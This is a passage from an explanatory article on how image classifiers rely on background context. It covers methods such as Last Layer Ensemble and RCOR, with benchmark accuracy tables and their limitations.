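Li and colleagues' Last Layer Ensemble method starts with a list of known cues. It makes altered pictures for each cue and trains a separate last layer on each kind, all using the same features. Another small classifier estimates which kind of alteration a new picture resembles and sets the weight of each last layer accordingly. On UrbanCars, accuracy was 96.7% on the usual mix and 90.8% when both cues were misleading. The second figure was a large improvement, while accuracy on the usual mix fell by less than one point. However, the researchers knew both cues in advance and could easily swap them because they had assembled the pictures themselves.

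Evidence for the same trade-off in real photographs is weaker. ImageNet's training pictures of cartons often have a Chinese watermark, and adding a similar watermark to test pictures made ResNet-50 label more of them "carton". Training the model's last layer with altered backgrounds reduced its background gap from 5.2 to 4.7 points, but the watermark's effect on accuracy for real cartons grew from 30 to 36 points. ImageNet has only 50 test pictures of cartons, so that increase comes from three pictures. Over all 1,000 classes, the watermark did slightly less harm after this training.

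### Removing context or using it more carefully

The training methods above mostly aim to remove the background's influence. Janouskova and colleagues object because context is sometimes needed. Their examples include a bear whose distinctive facial markings are partly hidden, and a dog that is almost impossible to recognise as an individual without its owners beside it.

Their method, RCOR, labels the object and the whole picture separately and then chooses between the two answers. The detector OWLv2 first draws boxes around anything that looks like an object, without naming it, and gives each box an objectness score *w*. A classifier then labels each cropped box and the whole picture, with a confidence *p* for each answer. The method picks the box with the highest *w* × *p* and compares it with the whole picture:

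use the box's label if *w*(box) × *p*(box) > *w*(highest) × *p*(whole picture); otherwise, use the whole picture's label

Here *w*(highest) is the highest objectness score of any box. If the chosen box has that score, the method uses the more confident answer. For example, if a classifier labels a clear dog on a beach "dog" with 0.9 confidence from the crop but "seal" with 0.6 from the whole picture, the method returns "dog". It also returns "dog" when a dog in a garden is so blurred that the classifier gives "cat" with 0.4 confidence from the crop but "dog" with 0.7 from the whole picture.

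This resembles experiments from 2016 in which Zhu and colleagues trained separate networks on objects and backgrounds. They also combined such networks, but their method needed either the object's true position or an average over 100 proposed boxes.

The researchers tested RCOR with ConvNeXt, an image classifier, and SigLIP2, a vision-language model. The table shows accuracy without any extra training. The animal photographs come from CounterAnimal, which separates backgrounds on which CLIP does well from rarer ones on which it does badly. Hard ImageNet contains classes with especially strong links between object and background:

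| Photographs | ConvNeXt, whole picture | ConvNeXt, crop | ConvNeXt, combined | SigLIP2, whole picture | SigLIP2, crop | SigLIP2, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.4% | 82.2% | 83.4% | 82.1% | 77.2% | 82.4% |
| Animals, common backgrounds | 87.3% | 89.2% | 90.0% | 92.0% | 91.0% | 92.6% |
| Animals, rare backgrounds | 71.6% | 77.6% | 77.7% | 82.4% | 83.0% | 84.3% |
| ObjectNet | 25.7% | 39.3% | 37.9% | 60.7% | 59.4% | 64.0% |
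| Hard ImageNet | 81.3% | 76.4% | 81.3% | 74.4% | 57.3% | 73.1% |

Cropping alone helped ConvNeXt with unusual backgrounds but lowered SigLIP2's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs by 5 points. Combining the two answers recovered that loss and kept most of the benefit on unusual backgrounds.

In some of these tests, simply cropping the centre of each photograph, without looking for an object, worked almost as well as the combined method. On ObjectNet, ConvNeXt scored 37.5% with the centre crop and 37.9% with the combined method. On animals with rare backgrounds, it scored 76.7% with the centre crop and 77.7% with the combined method. Much of the gain may therefore come from enlarging the middle of the picture, where the object usually is.

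Most of the gap between common and rare backgrounds also remained after cropping. ConvNeXt scored 15.6 points lower on rare backgrounds with the whole picture and 11.5 points lower with the crop. The crops still contain some background, and the animals in the rare scenes may also be harder to recognise.

Removing context improves accuracy when the background is designed to mislead. In Spawrious, an artificial collection of dog pictures, each breed has its own type of background in training, and the backgrounds change in the test. A ResNet-50 classifier scored 80.9% on whole pictures, 96.4% when trained and tested on crops, and 91.9% when it used both. On Waterbirds, accuracy for the worst group was 88.5% with the whole picture, 92.1% with the crop and 91.4% with both.

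The opposite result holds for fungi, because species often grow in particular surroundings. On FungiTastic, a collection of fungus photographs, ConvNeXt scored 47.6% on whole pictures and 45.0% when trained and tested on crops. Combining the two gave 48.2%. BioCLIP, a model for identifying living things, fell from 18.6% to 13.6% when given only crops. The drop may not all be due to lost context, since OWLv2 also located the fungi less precisely than other objects.

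Context can also help or mislead a model on individual pictures. CLIP labelled a tightly cropped car "plug" with 46% confidence but recognised it as a car in the full picture. It labelled an apple a tennis ball in the full picture but "apple" with 99% confidence in the crop. Janouskova and colleagues also describe work by Taesiri and colleagues on part of ImageNet, where a classifier trained on backgrounds correctly labelled nearly 75% of the pictures that a classifier trained on objects got wrong.

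These results support keeping context available and relying on it mainly when the object is unclear, at least where the usual surroundings are still a fair guide. But RCOR only compares confidence scores, so it can't distinguish a confident answer based on a useful background from one based on a misleading background. If the whole picture of an empty kennel gives "dog" a confidence of 0.8 and no label scores above 0.3 for the crop of its doorway, the method reports a dog. The researchers tested it only on pictures that contain an object to name.
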